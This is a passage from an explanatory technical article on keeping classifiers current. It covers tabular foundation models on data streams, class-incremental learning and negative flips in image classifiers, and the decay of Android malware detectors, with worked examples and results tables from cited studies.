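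| SAM-kNN | Nearest neighbours | 75.5% | 0.45 ms | $0.05 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | One decision tree | 69.4% | 0.32 ms | $0.03 |

TabFM was the most accurate on eight streams. On the stream with abrupt drift, a version of TabPFN trained on artificial data that changes over time beat it by half a point but took 599 ms per prediction.

More than half of TabFM's lead over Streaming Random Patches came from two streams. It was 21 points ahead on the smart meters and 12 on the webcam images, but its average lead on the other seven was less than 4 points. With only nine streams, even first place on every one would not have been statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

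Design mattered more than size for accuracy. TabFM has 1.64 billion parameters and TabICL has 27.6 million, but their accuracies differ by less than a point. TabPFN is about as large as TabICL but 5.5 points less accurate.

SAM-kNN did well where similar inputs belong to the same class. It beat both tree ensembles in the table on the webcam images and on the stream with incremental drift, whose classes form clusters. It scored only 58.6% on the stream with recurring drift, where always guessing the most common class so far scored 52.3%. On electricity prices it scored 82.5%, below the 85.3% from repeating the last label.

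Verma and colleagues also ran a small test with irrelevant features, in which nearest neighbours and the foundation models used the same stored examples. With the best window size for each, accuracy around the first change was 76.6% for nearest neighbours and 88.6% for TabFM. The test used only one artificial stream, but the gap suggests that much of the foundation models' advantage comes from having learned how to compare examples.

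Their speed is a serious limit. TabFM takes 167 ms per case, so one GPU can classify about six cases a second, or half a million a day. A busy payments system would need many GPUs, or would have to send only doubtful cases to the model. SAM-kNN also stores examples but is over 350 times as fast, because it doesn't pass 1,000 rows through a large network for every prediction.

The foundation models also recovered faster after the first abrupt drift. Adaptive Random Forest and SAM-kNN never got back even to the lowest accuracy level that the researchers tracked before the next drift arrived. Trees are slow because each split needs statistical evidence. The usual test, the Hoeffding bound, needs about

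*n* = *R*² ln(1/*δ*) / (2*η*²)

examples at a leaf, a branch end of the tree, to confirm that one split is better than another by a margin *η*. Here *R* is the range of the quality measure and *δ* the accepted chance of error. With *R* = 1, *η* = 0.1 and *δ* of one in ten million, that is about 800 examples for each leaf, and the tree needs them again after every reset. A foundation model can use a new row for its next prediction.

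### How many rows to keep

Memory size mattered more than any clever rule for choosing rows. The table shows TabICL with a window of the latest rows:

| Rows kept | Accuracy on weather | Accuracy on abrupt drift | Time per prediction on weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.8% | 92.1% | 22 ms |
| 250 | 79.6% | 93.5% | 21 ms |
| 500 | 81.4% | 93.8% | 24 ms |
| 1,000 | 81.8% | 93.5% | 72 ms |

Increasing the memory from 500 to 1,000 rows tripled the time, because attention compares the rows with one another and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows. The larger memory was also slightly less accurate on the abrupt stream.

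A window of 1,000 rows needs 1,000 new examples to replace its contents after an abrupt change. After 300 new examples, 70% of its rows still follow the old rule. In a small test with irrelevant features, TabICL with a 50-row window needed 60 new examples to get back to 90% of its earlier accuracy. With a 1,000-row window, it needed 601.

In that test, TabICL scored 87.8% with the best fixed window size and 92.3% with the best size for each moment, picked in hindsight. A rule that chose among all the sizes as the stream went on reached 89.3%, which suggests that adjusting the window's length, as SAM-kNN does, is worth trying with these models.

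### Late labels and old context

Label delay hurts every method that depends on recent examples. Verma and colleagues held back each label until 100 or 1,000 further examples had arrived. These are average accuracies on four of the streams:

| Method | No delay | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM, latest rows | 86.9% | 85.0% | 75.9% |
| TabICL, latest rows | 85.7% | 83.8% | 74.8% |
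| Streaming Random Patches | 79.2% | 77.6% | 69.2% |
| SAM-kNN | 69.1% | 68.5% | 65.0% |

TabFM stayed ahead at every delay because it started higher, but it lost 11 points at the longest delay, slightly more than the tree ensemble. About 70% of its loss came from the smart meters, where its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 61.3%. On the weather stream it lost only 1.4 points, and even with the longest delay it beat every tree ensemble that got its labels immediately.

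The delay adds to the time it takes to replace the memory's contents. With a window of 1,000 rows and a delay of 1,000 examples, the window contains nothing from the new concept for the first 1,000 examples after a change, and it still contains old rows until 2,000 have passed.

An owner might also add rows to the context only now and then, to save time. The researchers tested this with TabICL by adding the new rows every 10, 100 or 1,000 examples:

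| Stream | Every example | Every 10 | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 81.8% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Smart meters | 90.6% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| Abrupt drift | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Recurring drift | 76.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 73.7% |

Refreshing the context every 10 examples barely reduced accuracy, but refreshing it every 1,000 lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points on the smart-meter data. Refreshing less often saved little time. On the weather stream, the time per prediction fell only from 31.5 to 27.1 ms, because the software reprocessed the whole context for each prediction, even when no row had changed.

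In the earlier *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave a newer version of TabPFN a fixed training set as context and tested it on data that had drifted. XGBoost's boosted trees were more accurate, and the gap was wider when the correct classes had changed than when only the inputs had. TabPFN also favoured the more common classes. These results are consistent with the stream comparison, because the test left out the updates that give these models their advantage on streams.

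### What a full memory throws away

A word-counting spam filter can keep the effect of every message it has counted, whereas in a memory of 1,000 rows each new row replaces an old one. A wrong label therefore disappears after 1,000 more examples, but the classifier also loses whatever stops appearing in the stream. The artificial stream with recurring drift switches between three rules every 5,000 examples, so when a rule returns, a window of 1,000 rows contains none of the earlier examples labelled under it.

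SAM-kNN's long-term memory is meant for such cases, but it keeps old examples only if they don't contradict recent ones. When an old rule returns, the most useful examples are those that contradicted the rule that replaced it, and SAM-kNN may have deleted them. This may be one reason for its poor score on that stream, along with irrelevant features.

Lourenço and colleagues proposed DualFIFO, a simple way to split the rows stored for a foundation model. Of 1,000 rows, 750 are the most recent and 250 are older ones, balanced between the classes. When the older part is full, the program deletes the oldest row of the class with the most rows there. In a stream of payments with 1% fraud, a plain window of 1,000 holds about 10 fraudulent payments. With the split, the recent part holds 7 or 8 and the older part can build up to about 125. But collecting those 125 takes about 12,500 payments, so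 some of them show older methods of fraud.

With TabPFN, DualFIFO averaged 82.8% accuracy on seven real streams, compared with 78.9% for the best tree ensemble. The test didn't compare it with a plain window of recent rows, so it couldn't show whether the split helped. Verma and colleagues made that comparison and found 80.4% for DualFIFO and 80.5% for the latest 1,000 rows. The split did slightly better on balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight (77.0% against 76.2%), so it may be worth using when rare classes matter most.

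Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, refined the choice of older rows in a method called CURE. It also keeps 750 recent rows and 250 older ones, and applies two rules to the older part:

1. Admit a row leaving the recent part only if the model was unsure when it first predicted its class. The measure is entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. A prediction of 50% for each of two classes scores 1, one of 90% to 10% scores 0.47, and one of 99% to 1% scores 0.08. With a threshold of 0.4, the program keeps the first two and drops the third.
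2. When the older part is full, find the two most similar rows within its largest class and delete the one less like that class's recent rows. If the store holds 6, 6.1 and 7 in class B, losing the 6.1 or the 6 changes very little.

CURE beat DualFIFO on all six streams in the main test of these rules, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Those figures also use the best of several thresholds for each stream. With the least favourable threshold, CURE fell just behind DualFIFO on the smart meters and led by at most 0.24 points elsewhere. Every policy in that test kept a store of older rows, so the test also had no plain window for comparison. In the nine-stream comparison, CURE averaged 85.7%, while the same model using the latest 1,000 rows averaged 86.0%.

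CURE did help when labels arrived late on the smart meters. With a delay of 1,000 examples it reached 63.8%, compared with 59.7% for the latest rows and 61.3% for TabFM. With a delay that long, even the latest labelled rows are fairly old, so it makes sense to choose rows by how informative they are instead of by age. On the other three streams in that test, CURE at best matched a plain window or came within 0.1 points of it. An owner without long label delays should probably start with the latest rows and focus on tuning the memory size.

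### Paying for the context once

Processing the context takes most of the time, so the owner can save more by doing it less often than by choosing better rows. One way is to classify several cases together. For TabICL on the weather stream, Verma and colleagues estimated a fixed time of 26.1 ms per call plus 0.013 ms per case. A hundred cases together would take about 27.4 ms, or 0.27 ms each, which is faster than SAM-kNN's average. But the first case has to wait for the other 99, and the context is out of date by the end of the batch. On the smart meters, TabICL's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.5% with batches of 100.

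Another way is to keep the processed form of the context and reuse it until something changes. Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams*, built a system called SAIL that does this. It groups the labelled examples of each class into small clusters as they arrive, and gives recent examples more weight. SAIL builds a new context when the clusters' weights have shifted enough since the last rebuild. For example, if two clusters held 60% and 40% of a class's weight and now hold 30% and 70%, the shift for that class is half the sum of the changes, (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The tests used thresholds from 0.02 to 0.25. SAIL also rebuilds the context when the ADWIN detector finds a change in the model's error rate.

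The clusters also let SAIL shrink the context by including one example from each cluster instead of every example. When the context held every example since the last change, accuracy was 84.5%, with a median of 2,650 rows and 120 ms per prediction. With at most 2,000 clusters, accuracy fell by 1 point, the number of rows by 60% and the time by 80%. With 800 clusters or fewer, accuracy fell further.

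SAIL's cluster signal gave higher accuracy with less computation than rebuilding at fixed intervals. Rebuilding only after a change in the error rate did poorly, which agrees with Dasari's result for ADWIN. The cluster signal can detect a change in the data before the model makes more mistakes. Neves and colleagues chose their 12 streams from 80 candidates partly because they drifted or were hard to predict from earlier data, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary streams.

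In tests with plain windows, frequent rebuilding reduced errors more than enlarging the window did, and very large windows could make the model worse. In the nine-stream comparison, update frequency mattered mainly for the smart meters. The choice of difficult streams probably explains most of the difference between these results.

SAIL still has to reprocess the whole context at each rebuild. In current models, every row can affect how the network represents the others, so adding one row means recomputing every row's representation. Verma and colleagues trained small models in which each row depends only on earlier rows, so the program can process a row once when it arrives and then reuse the result. With 2,000 rows on the weather stream, this cut the time per prediction from 59 ms to 7 ms with nearly the same accuracy. With 128 rows, it was slower than full processing. The small models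 were less accurate than TabICL, about 75% against 82%, so the design is not yet ready to replace existing models.

This design also makes it harder to withdraw an example. In an ordinary store, deleting a row removes its influence completely. Here, if the program used that row when processing later ones, their stored forms can still reflect it, and the owner would have to reprocess them all to be sure of removing its influence.

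## Image classifiers taught new classes

Suppose a wildlife camera has a classifier that tells cats from dogs, and its owner now wants it to recognise foxes too. A nearest-neighbour classifier would need only a few labelled fox pictures added to its stored examples. But most image classifiers are neural networks, and if the owner continues training one on only fox pictures, it soon labels cats and dogs as foxes.

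### Why the old classes disappear

The lower layers of an image network turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the output layer turns the features into a score for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. All the classes share the lower layers, but each has its own row of weights in the output layer.

When a classifier trained on cats and dogs is updated only with fox pictures, its shared layers change, so a cat picture no longer produces the features that the cat weights fit. In the output layer, each training step raises the fox weights and lowers the cat and dog weights, and the update contains no cat or dog pictures to raise them again.

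Suppose the network has only two features, pointed ears and a long snout. A cat is (1, 0), a dog is (0, 1) and a fox is (1, 1). The weights are (2, 0) for cats, (0, 2) for dogs and (0, 0) for the new fox class. The network turns its scores *z* into probabilities with the softmax formula:

*p*(class) = e^(*z* of that class) / (sum of e^*z* over all classes)

The weights of every class then take the same kind of gradient step as in logistic regression. With a learning rate of 1, training on the fox picture has this effect on the cat picture:

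| | Cat score | Fox score | Prediction for the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 0.00 | Cat |
| After one step | 1.53 | 0.94 | Cat |
| After two steps | 1.30 | 1.41 | Fox |

The dog picture goes the same way. The features never changed in this example, so the output layer can cause the loss by itself.

The owner could freeze the cat and dog weights and train only the fox weights. After two training steps, the cat picture would have a cat score of 2 and a fox score of 1.63, and the network would classify all three animals correctly. But two more steps would raise the cat picture's fox score to 2.21, and the network would again classify the cat as a fox.

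*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) describes tests in which classes disappear from the training data and come back later. With plain further training, classifiers forgot classes roughly in proportion to how long they had been absent. Freezing the output weights of absent classes removed much of the bias towards recently seen ones.

### A hundred classes in five batches

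The classic diagnosis of this bias comes from *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019), by Wu, Chen and colleagues. They taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, 20 classes at a time, keeping a few images of earlier classes. By the fifth batch, the network strongly favoured the newest 20 classes.

To find out which part of the network was causing the errors, the researchers froze the lower layers and retrained only the output layer on all the images of old and new classes. Accuracy on the 100 classes improved by 20%. The features must therefore still have contained much information about the old classes that the original output layer was not using.

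This required all the old images, so it served only as a diagnosis. The proposed remedy multiplies the scores of the newest classes by one number and adds another, both learned from a small set of old and new images held back from training. In the fox example, subtracting 0.5 from every fox score after the second step is enough. The cat picture then scores higher for cat (1.30) than for fox (0.91), and the fox picture still scores higher for fox (2.31) than for cat (0.59).

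Some of the fall in accuracy comes from having more classes to choose from, not from forgetting. A classifier has a one in 20 chance of guessing right with 20 classes, and one in 100 with 100 classes. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) separates the two effects by testing the network on its early classes and letting it choose only among them. Measured this way, accuracy stayed fairly stable as more classes arrived, although average accuracy over all classes fell considerably.

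### Five methods on handwritten digits

Split MNIST, another standard test, dates from 2017. The network is trained on the ten handwritten digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. After each pair, it has to classify images of all the digits so far without being told which pair an image belongs to.

Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, compared five methods on this test, with 200 test images for each digit and five runs of each method:

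| Method | What changes when new digits arrive | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | All the weights, with replay of 50 stored images | 74.9% | 27.3 points |
| L2P | Small learned inputs to a frozen network, and its output layer | 47.1% | 41.8 points |
| InfLoRA | Small restricted weight changes, and the output layer | 71.4% | 5.8 points |
| TabPFN on a frozen network | Only the stored images | 63.8% | 9.3 points |
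| Latent Concept PFN | Only the stored images | 79.4% | 7.2 points |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. DER++ trained a small network from scratch, while L2P and InfLoRA started from a large one pretrained on photographs. Latent Concept PFN, the researchers' own method, was pretrained on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits than photographs do.

L2P did worst, even though its main network was frozen. It trained its output layer on two new digits at a time with no old images, much as in the fox example.

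### Replaying old images

Replay mixes stored images of old classes into the update, so that a cat picture does sometimes push the cat weights back up. In DER++, each training step adds up three errors:

1. the error on a batch of new images;
2. half the error on a draw of stored images;
3. half the difference between the network's current scores for stored images and the scores it gave them when it first stored them.

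The third part preserves more than the label. For example, if the network once gave a sloppy 7 a fairly high score for 1 as well, the stored scores record the resemblance between that image and a 1.

In the digit test, DER++ trained on 2,000 new images per pair, 15 times each. It replayed nearly all of its 50 stored images twice in each of the 240 training steps, or up to 480 times each per pair. Repeating 50 images that often can let a network fit them perfectly without doing well on other images of the old digits, which probably explains much of the 27-point forgetting.

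Replay also leaves some bias in the output layer. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) points out that with a small store, most training images still come from new classes, so most steps lower the weights of old ones. The average output weights of the new classes ended up much larger than those of the old classes. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, describes several corrections, including one that ignores the output layer and predicts the class whose average features are closest to the image's.

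### Protecting important weights

If the owner can't keep old images, perhaps for privacy reasons, a penalty can discourage the network from changing the weights that matter most for old classes. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. It measures each weight's importance *F* by how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the network's probabilities for the old examples, and then adds a penalty to the training error:

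penalty = *λ* × sum over all weights of *F* × (new value − old value)²

Suppose one weight has an importance of 0.9 and another 0.01. Changing the first by 1 adds a penalty of 0.9*λ*, while changing the second by 1 adds only 0.01*λ*, so training changes the second weight where it can. The owner has to store every weight's old value and importance. For a network with 12 million weights, that is 24 million numbers, or about 96 MB.

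The penalty does little to reduce the bias towards new classes. The fox example froze the cat and dog weights, which is the same as giving them an infinite penalty, and the fox score still overtook the cat score after four steps. The fox weights are new, so they have no old values to protect, and fox pictures contain no information on how a cat should score. In the tests with returning classes, penalty methods collapsed along with plain further training unless the researchers froze the absent classes' output weights.

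InfLoRA replaces the penalty with a restriction that allows weight changes only in directions that earlier training did not use. It had the lowest forgetting on the digits, but its final accuracy was 8 points below that of Latent Concept PFN.

Penalties work better alongside old data than in place of it. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues added 13 kinds of request to a voice assistant's classifier, which already recognised 47, and trained it on old and new examples together. EWC lowered the negative flip rate from 2.4% to 2.0% and barely changed accuracy, which was 83.6% with it and 83.8% without, but training took 1.9 times as long.

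### A frozen network with class averages

Another option is to leave the whole network alone. The owner runs the images of a new class through a frozen network and stores a summary of their features. Książek, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2025), in *FeNeC*, do this as follows:

1. Train a network on the first group of classes, then freeze it.
2. For each new class, compute the features of its images and group them into clusters.
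3. Store the centre of each cluster, along with a table of how the features vary together within the class.
4. Classify a new picture by a vote among the nearest centres, with closer ones counting for more.

With one cluster per class, the centre is the class average. More clusters help when a class contains images that look different, such as cats seen from the front and from behind.

The table in step 3 changes how the method measures distance. Suppose wing length and body length have a correlation of 0.8 within a species of bird. A bird one unit above average in both is just large, and its squared distance from the average is 1.1. A bird with wings one unit above average and a body one unit below has a squared distance of 10. The ordinary squared distance is 2 for both birds.

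These tables take up most of the storage. With *C* classes, *K* clusters per class and *d* features, the method stores

*C* × *d* × (*K* + *d*) numbers

For 100 classes, 512 features and one cluster per class, the summaries contain about 26 million numbers, of which 51,200 are averages. At four bytes each, they take up 105 MB, about two-thirds the size of all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. The saving is much greater with large photographs, and the summaries don't contain the images.

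The frozen features must already separate the new classes. Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Modular Classification*, built class averages from images found by searching the web for each class name. For each prediction, their system also looks up similar items among the stored features of about 700,000 images and 200,000 texts for 1,000 classes. They trained a small part of the system on four labelled images per class from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested it on ten other data sets without further training. Accuracy averaged 66%, compared with 54% for CLIP, the underlying frozen network, using class names alone. But it ranged from 93.5% on everyday objects to 26.3% on models of aircraft. Averaging more pictures of aircraft won't help much if the network gives similar features to all of them.

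### Fixed weights and a growing memory

Narayanan and colleagues' Latent Concept PFN also leaves all its weights fixed, but it keeps labelled images instead of averages. It uses TabPFN, the tabular model that predicts from stored rows, as its final stage. The preparation happens before the first digit arrives:

1. Take images of handwritten letters, each with notes on seven properties such as "curve", "loop" and "horizontal stroke".
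2. Train an encoder, a network that turns each image into 16 numbers, so that TabPFN can classify new images from a few labelled ones. The 16 numbers must also allow a simple formula to recover the seven properties.
3. Vary the exercises. In some, the labels follow a random rule, so the encoder can't rely on remembering letters. In others, the images are distorted while the labels stay the same.
4. Freeze everything.

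After that, teaching the model a digit means storing five labelled images of it. To classify a new image, the model encodes it together with all the stored ones and gives TabPFN the resulting table. It does this 128 times with slight random variations and averages the probabilities. A class with no stored images gets a probability of zero.

Although the weights retain what was learned, the classifier can still forget old classes because each new class competes with them. In the worst case across five runs, accuracy on the digits 2 and 3 fell from 80% to 56% when 6 and 7 were added. Of the 320 images classified correctly before, 108 were misclassified afterwards (negative flips), and 92 of these were 2s classified as 7s. Another 12 images must have changed from incorrect to correct, since 224 of the 400 were correct afterwards.

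The properties that the encoder assigned to the images had changed by only 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem was that many of the 2s looked like the letter "z", with a horizontal and a diagonal stroke, and so did three of the five stored 7s. Of the 116 previously correct 2s that looked like a "z", 72% became errors, compared with 25% of the other 2s. The owner could probably fix some of these errors by storing a few more 2s of that kind, though the researchers didn't test this.

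Latent Concept PFN was less successful when the classes stayed the same and the images changed. On digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, it scored 78.9%, compared with 91.8% for DER++ and 95.8% for InfLoRA. On detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays from four hospitals, it scored 74.9%, compared with 77.7% for DER++ and 81.4% for InfLoRA. DER++ and InfLoRA trained on all of each hospital's images, up to 15,000, while Latent Concept PFN stored 32 per hospital. The version of TabPFN it uses supports at most ten classes, so the ten digits already reach that limit.

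| Remedy | What the owner has to store |
|---|---|
| Replay | Some old images and, in DER++, the network's earlier scores for them |
| Weight penalty | The old value and the importance of every weight |
| Frozen network with averages | One or more averages per class and, in FeNeC, a table of how features vary together |
| Growing memory | A few labelled images per class, which the model reads for every prediction |

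### Mistakes that survive full retraining

An owner who has kept every old image can avoid the bias by retraining on old and new classes together, but this still produces negative flips. Yan and colleagues found that even two networks trained on identical data make different mistakes, and that adding classes increases negative flips. They trained one network on 500 ImageNet classes and another on all 1,000. The second network's training data included every image used to train the first, but its error rate on the original 500 classes was 23.7%, compared with 19.3% for the first, and its negative flip rate was 8.1%.

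One reason predictions can change after an update is that a new class can score nearly as high as the correct one. Ricci and colleagues describe this in terms of the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. If a cat picture scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog, its margin is 2. Adding a fox class that scores 2.5 on the same picture cuts the margin to 0.5, and a slight difference between training runs can then change the prediction.

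### Copying the old version where it was right

The remedy that Yan and colleagues proposed in 2020, focal distillation, trains the new network to give the correct labels and also to imitate the old network's scores. Imitation counts six times as much on training images that the old network classified correctly. They tested it on the pair of identical networks:

| Training of the new network | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
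|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Imitate the old network equally on all images | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Imitate it only where it was right | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |

Surprisingly, imitating the old network only on the images it got right did worse than imitating it on all of them. According to the researchers, the new network needs to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all the images to learn it well. Giving too much weight to the images the old network got right also made the results worse. Raising that weight from 6 to 21 increased the error rate to 33.55% and the negative flip rate to 6.94%.

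The trade-off between negative flips and accuracy was worse in more realistic updates. When the new network was trained on twice as many images per class, focal distillation cut negative flips from 3.98% to 2.85% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.77%, which lost more than a fifth of the update's accuracy gain. When the update added 500 classes, for which the old network's outputs provide no guidance, focal distillation cut negative flips only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

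Averaging the scores of many networks reduces flips without this loss of accuracy, because the random differences between training runs partly cancel out. Replacing one group of 16 networks with another gave a negative flip rate of 1.70% and an error rate of 26%. But the owner has to run 16 networks for every prediction.

### Averaging two sets of weights

Schumann and colleagues reduced flips after training had finished, by mixing the weights of the old and new versions:

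mixed weights = *α* × old weights + (1 − *α*) × new weights

In the fox example, an equal mix of the original weights and the weights after two steps classifies all three animals correctly. The cat picture scores 1.65 for cat and 0.70 for fox, and the fox picture scores 1.41 for fox and 1.30 for cat. If the original weights make up 60% of the mix, the fox picture scores higher for cat and dog than for fox. The original weights had not been trained on foxes, so their share has to stay limited.

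Mixing the old and new weights works only if the new version started from the old one. Two networks trained separately can use different weights for the same purpose, so their average may do neither network's job. On the voice assistant data, the separately trained version ended up three times as far from the old weights as the version that started from them, and mixtures that included it were inaccurate.

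These are the results for that data set. In both updates, the researchers trained on all the old examples as well as the new ones:

| Version | More examples: accuracy | More examples: negative flips | More classes: accuracy | More classes: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 81.8% | – | 68.8% | – |
| Trained again without the old weights | 83.4% | 3.3% | 83.9% | 3.2% |
| Trained further from the old weights | 83.2% | 2.8% | 83.8% | 2.4% |
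| Mixed | 83.4% | 1.4% | 83.2% | 1.4% |

Mixing cut negative flips by more than half. It did not lower accuracy when examples were added, but lowered it by 0.7 points when classes were added. It did not help when a news classifier went from three topics to four, where the negative flip rate was 3.6% with mixing and 3.5% without the old weights. The training sets had at most 1,500 examples, so the results may differ for large image networks.

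The owner can choose *α* without retraining by trying several values on reference cases. With EWC, each new setting requires another training run. If users complain about a new version, the owner can move it a little closer to the old one the same day.

### Keeping room around the old classes

Ricci and colleagues' 2025 method protects the margins of old classes during full retraining by adding a constant to the scores of all new classes, then removing it at deployment.

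Suppose the constant is 1.5 and there are two classes, cat (old) and fox (new). A fox picture scores 1 for fox and 0 for cat. Adding the constant to the fox score gives fox a probability of 92%, so training hardly changes anything. A cat picture scores 2 for cat and 1 for fox. Adding the constant raises the fox score to 2.5, so the network appears to be wrong and training pushes the cat score well above the fox score. Without the constant, both pictures would have a probability of 73% for the correct class and receive equally strong corrections.

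On its own, the constant makes the network neglect new classes. The method therefore trains a second network in the ordinary way on all the classes, then trains the final network to imitate both this network and the old one, giving each more weight on images it classified correctly. The owner needs all the images, the old network and enough computing power to train two new networks.

Half of the classes in each test were new. The error rates for new classes below follow from the published rates for old classes and for all classes:

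| Update | Training | Error on old classes | Error on new classes | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, same network design | Ordinary | 40.4% | 37.8% | 14.0% |
| | Margin-preserving | 34.3% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained network, only the output layer trained | Ordinary | 19.4% | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| | Margin-preserving | 15.2% | 23.9% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, larger new network | Ordinary | 22.3% | 30.4% | 6.1% |
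| | Margin-preserving | 19.2% | 30.7% | 3.8% |

The paper's headline comparison makes the method seem to have almost no downside, because the overall error rate hardly changed on CIFAR-100. But higher error on the new classes offset most of the improvement on the old ones. With the pretrained network, the error fell by 4.3 points on old classes and rose by 4.1 on new ones. ImageNet was the only dataset where the old classes improved with almost no increase in error on the new ones. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the owner added the classes. For example, a wildlife service that bought the update to add foxes as a new class and count them may not want it.

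The pretrained example also shows that freezing the features doesn't prevent negative flips. The owner trained only the output layer, on all the data, and 7.1% of the test images of old classes still went from correctly to incorrectly classified.

### Predicting which cases will break

If some flips are unavoidable, the owner could try to spot them as they happen and send those cases to the old version. Yan and colleagues found that images that became negative flips tended to have uncertain predictions, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from the rest.

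Sheng and Lu studied the same question for language models in 2026. In their study, each new version was a different model from the same developer, not the old one with added labels. They compared five pairs of versions, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On one multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The models had to answer without working through the problem and were right only about a third of the time, so many of Llama 3's correct answers to those questions may have been lucky guesses.

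The researchers tested two kinds of warning signal. One is the new version's confidence in its answer. The other compares the two versions, for example by how much more probability the new version assigns to its answer than the old version does. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random case that didn't flip, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger test. But those scores cover only questions that the old version got right, and an owner can't know whether a new question is one of them. On all the questions, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on hard questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back gains nothing.

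Comparing versions helped more often on harder mathematics and on programming, where an answer can read fluently and still be wrong. No signal was best for every task or every pair of versions, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

Sheng and Lu then sent the 10% of cases with the highest estimated risk back to the old version:

| Update and test | Flips caught by confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
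|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming functions | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma update gained accuracy from this, and its 29.4% is 5 flips out of 17. In the other two cases, switching to the old version's answers lost at least as many correct answers as it gained. The researchers also chose the comparison signal for each row after seeing the results, so an owner who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse. The owner would also have to run both versions on every case to compare them, including the 90% that stay with the new one.

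## Malware detectors with few labels

A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign. Its owner has correct labels for only a small share of the new programs that arrive, whereas the owner of an image classifier can usually get a label for every new picture. The malware detector's owner therefore has to decide which programs an analyst should examine and whether the detector can safely label the rest itself.

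Many of these detectors examine a program without running it. For an Android app, they list the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains, and record each item as present or absent.

### Why detectors decay

Android changes, developers change their habits, and malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of malware that first sends stolen data by text message and later switches to an encrypted web connection. The malware still steals data, but the detector no longer finds the features it learned to associate with theft.

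*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for testing malware detectors. It contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and about 37% are malicious. The labels come from VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus products. An app counts as malicious if at least four products flag it and as benign if none does. The benchmark excludes apps with one to three flags, so it leaves out many of the cases that an analyst would find hardest.

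They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, froze them and tested them on later years. These are the results for LightGBM's boosted trees:

| Test apps from | F1 score | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms are given as a share of benign apps. The F1 score combines both kinds of error and ignores benign apps that the detector classified correctly:

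F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

F1 exaggerates the decay in the last two years. The 2025 data contain 44,640 benign apps and only 23 malicious ones. A detector that caught all 23 but raised false alarms on 1.3% of the benign apps would have an F1 of only about 7%. The share of malware missed is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common malware is. It rose from under 2% to 64%.

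The false alarm rate stayed low, which suggests that the frozen detector tends to classify unfamiliar apps as benign. An owner who watches only for complaints about blocked apps would therefore not notice the detector getting worse.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, looked for the cause of decay in individual features. They tested whether each feature was significantly more common in malware or in benign programs, first in the training data and then in the next batch. Their stability score is the share of features that keep their association minus the share that lose or reverse it. If 50 of 100 features keep their association, 20 lose or reverse it and 30 never had one, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Periods with a higher score tended to have a higher F1, with a correlation of 0.72 on Windows programs and 0.58 on Android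 apps. The owner needs labels for the new batch to compute the score, so it is more useful for explaining decay than for predicting it.

### What a label costs

According to Haque, Kamol and colleagues, more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month, and an analyst can review about 80 programs a day. Reviewing every app would take roughly 180 full-time analysts. Antivirus companies can supply labels more cheaply, but they may take weeks to agree on how to label a new variant.

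Early labels can also be wrong. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEED* that labels from services such as VirusTotal can keep changing for months. A wrong label does the most harm in a replay store, because the detector trains on it again at every update. Their system can therefore wait one, three or eleven months before storing a newly labelled program.

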